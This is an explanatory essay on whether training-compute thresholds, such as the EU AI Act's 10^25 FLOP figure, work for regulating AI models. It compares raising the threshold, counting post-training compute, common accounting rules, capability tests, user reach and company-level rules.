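Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her argument and extends her criticism to distillation and to fine-tuning that uses less than 1% of pre-training compute.

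Shortly before, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended thresholds as only an "initial filter", an argument that *International Agreements on AI Safety* summarises. A filter can tolerate some mistakes. If it selects a harmless model, the developer loses time and money on an assessment, but a dangerous model that it misses may go unassessed.

Hooker's point about a changing relationship has held up well. OpenAI released o1 within months of her paper, and later replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5, a more capable model that probably used less training compute. Heim has since accepted part of the criticism. In the 2025 study for the Commission, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release.

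It is too early to know whether she was right that thresholds would fail to reduce risk, because Europe's enforcement powers date only from August 2026 and New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect. The filter argument fits European law better than American law because the Commission can correct the filter's mistakes through rebuttals and designations, while California's officials can't. Crossing California's threshold also leads mainly to disclosure by the developer rather than examination by the state.

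A filter is also of little use without enough people to examine the models it selects. The AI Office's safety unit still had only about 40 staff in the autumn of 2026, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarises.

Erben and colleagues write that compute thresholds would become useless if developers stopped training larger base models and kept improving old ones with post-training that uses little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. Developers have since moved partly in that direction. Cursor built two models on the same version of Kimi K2.5, and OpenAI reportedly used GPT-4o as the base for several generations. But Cursor's later training took several times as much compute as training the base model, so that work could still show up in a cumulative total. A count of pre-training alone would have missed most of it.

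### The dispute over 10^25

Europe's threshold dates from negotiations in 2023, when few models had reached it. Erben and colleagues forecast that between 25 and 2,007 models would have passed it by various dates up to August 2026, a range that shows how little outsiders know. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the current figure covers older models that probably don't pose systemic risks.

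Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for a different reason, to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. According to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025), independent experts who had helped draft the risk sections of the EU's code of practice called for a higher threshold. They also wanted the AI Office to have far more staff, so they weren't simply asking for less supervision.

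In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) go further and question whether compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, measure of a model's risk. They ask the AI Office to reconsider compute's role altogether. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank that received support for the project from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

If the Commission changed the number by delegated act, the change would take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objected in time. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk.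 Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Article 51 still set the figure at 10^25 in July, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act on it since.

Raising the compute threshold and changing what counts toward it are sometimes proposed for the same reason, but only changing what counts alters how models rank by counted compute. A higher threshold moves the cut-off and leaves the ranking as it was.

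| Model | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | 10^25, all training | 10^26, all training | 10^25, pre-training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model with little reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 10^23 | Over | Under | Over |
| Smaller reasoning model | 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Over | Under | Under |
| Very large reasoning model | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | Over | Over | Over |
| Small model distilled from a larger one | 5 × 10^23 | None | Under | Under | Under |

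Raising the threshold to 10^26 removes two of the models, regardless of how their developers trained them. Counting only pre-training removes the smaller reasoning model but keeps the older-style model, which may be less capable. Neither change affects the distilled model.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 is a tenfold change, while leaving out reinforcement learning lowers most disclosed totals by less than a fifth. If the Commission's main problem is too many models over the threshold, a narrower count won't solve it. The Commission can narrow the count by revising its annex, without the delegated act needed to raise the threshold, but excluding all training after pre-training would conflict with Recital 111, which includes fine-tuning in the total.

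A tenfold increase might have been too much when Erben and colleagues proposed it. Epoch AI's estimates put only about three models above 10^26 FLOP in 2025, well short of the intended 10 to 20. But training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a developer whose largest model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP could pass 10^26 in less than a year, and any fixed threshold will capture 10 to 20 models only briefly.

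Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. They also consider tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Grok 4's training used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold would rise automatically as the largest runs grew, but companies couldn't plan around it, and a leading laboratory could move it by choosing when to disclose a large run.

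### Separate thresholds and common accounting

Ord has suggested a second, lower threshold for reasoning models. A law could cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model with more than 10^24 whose post-training lets it benefit from long reasoning. This would address the weakness of a single total, because even post-training that used little compute could bring a model within the law. Such a law would cover both DeepSeek-R1 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

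It is hard to decide which post-training qualifies. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* acknowledges that the rule would be more complex and less clear-cut. Reasoning is now a standard feature of new language models, so the lower figure could become the threshold for nearly all of them. A minimum number of reinforcement-learning operations would be clearer, but developers could easily stay under it. The s1 model, for example, gained long reasoning from a tiny amount of fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning.

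A common accounting standard would make the totals comparable without changing the threshold. Erben and colleagues found no standard method that works across different designs and kinds of training. Their proposal builds on measurement practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The official total would be the geometric mean of the hardware and architecture estimates (the square root of their product). For example, estimates of 1.19 × 10^25 and 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP fall on opposite sides of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and their geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25, just above it.

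This would settle many of the disputes about rollouts, graders and restarted runs, and give auditors something definite to check. But a consistent total isn't necessarily a better measure of capability. Combining the two estimates can also mix work the law counts with work it excludes, since chip records may include both. And each detailed rule gives developers a reason to prefer methods it doesn't cover, so someone would have to keep the standard up to date.

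### Testing models instead

Capability tests measure what a model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a way to identify the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities". It takes models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks and applies principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns in how the scores vary together. This produces one or a few overall measures that regulators can use to compare models. A distilled model or one with an unusually efficient design would be ranked by its capabilities.

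The main drawback of a capability test is that a developer can't run it before the model exists. The results also depend on how much compute the model may use for each answer, so the same model could be on either side of a capability threshold at 20% or 80% unless the test fixes that amount. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once most score near the top. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, cites this saturation and the lack of standard methods as reasons to keep the compute threshold for now and make a capability test optional.

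Tests can also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore rejects them as the main trigger but would use their results to adjust the compute threshold over time. Erben and colleagues also suggest that if a model performs unusually well for its reported compute, regulators could investigate whether the developer left some of it out. An efficient new method could prompt the same investigation, but regulators would want to know about that too.

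Another proposal is to consider a model's reach, meaning how widely people use it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that would make reach one criterion for systemic risk. This would suit harms such as bias and misinformation, which grow with the number of users. However, it would also subject more providers to regulation and require regulators to develop new expertise, and it would not identify a dangerous model that only a few people use.

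### Regulating the company

Rules could instead cover everything a company develops, based on its revenue or research spending. The company couldn't escape them by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning or by releasing only a distilled model. Such rules could also cover models that a company uses internally and experiments that never become products. Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute, so a rule about finished models doesn't cover much of what a company does with its chips. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentions such "developer-focused governance" as one possible response as compute thresholds weaken.

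Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, and the state laws already use it to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. But it only measures how much a company sells. A new laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it had many customers, while a large retailer with a modest chatbot would be well over a revenue threshold.

Research spending is a better guide to what a company is trying to build, but a law based on it would have to define AI research and decide how to treat chips that the company owns, rents or also uses to run its products. Such a law could also miss an efficient developer, particularly one that starts from published weights and avoids paying for pre-training. A company-based rule would still need a way to decide which of a large developer's models require close examination, and the state laws currently use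 training compute for that.
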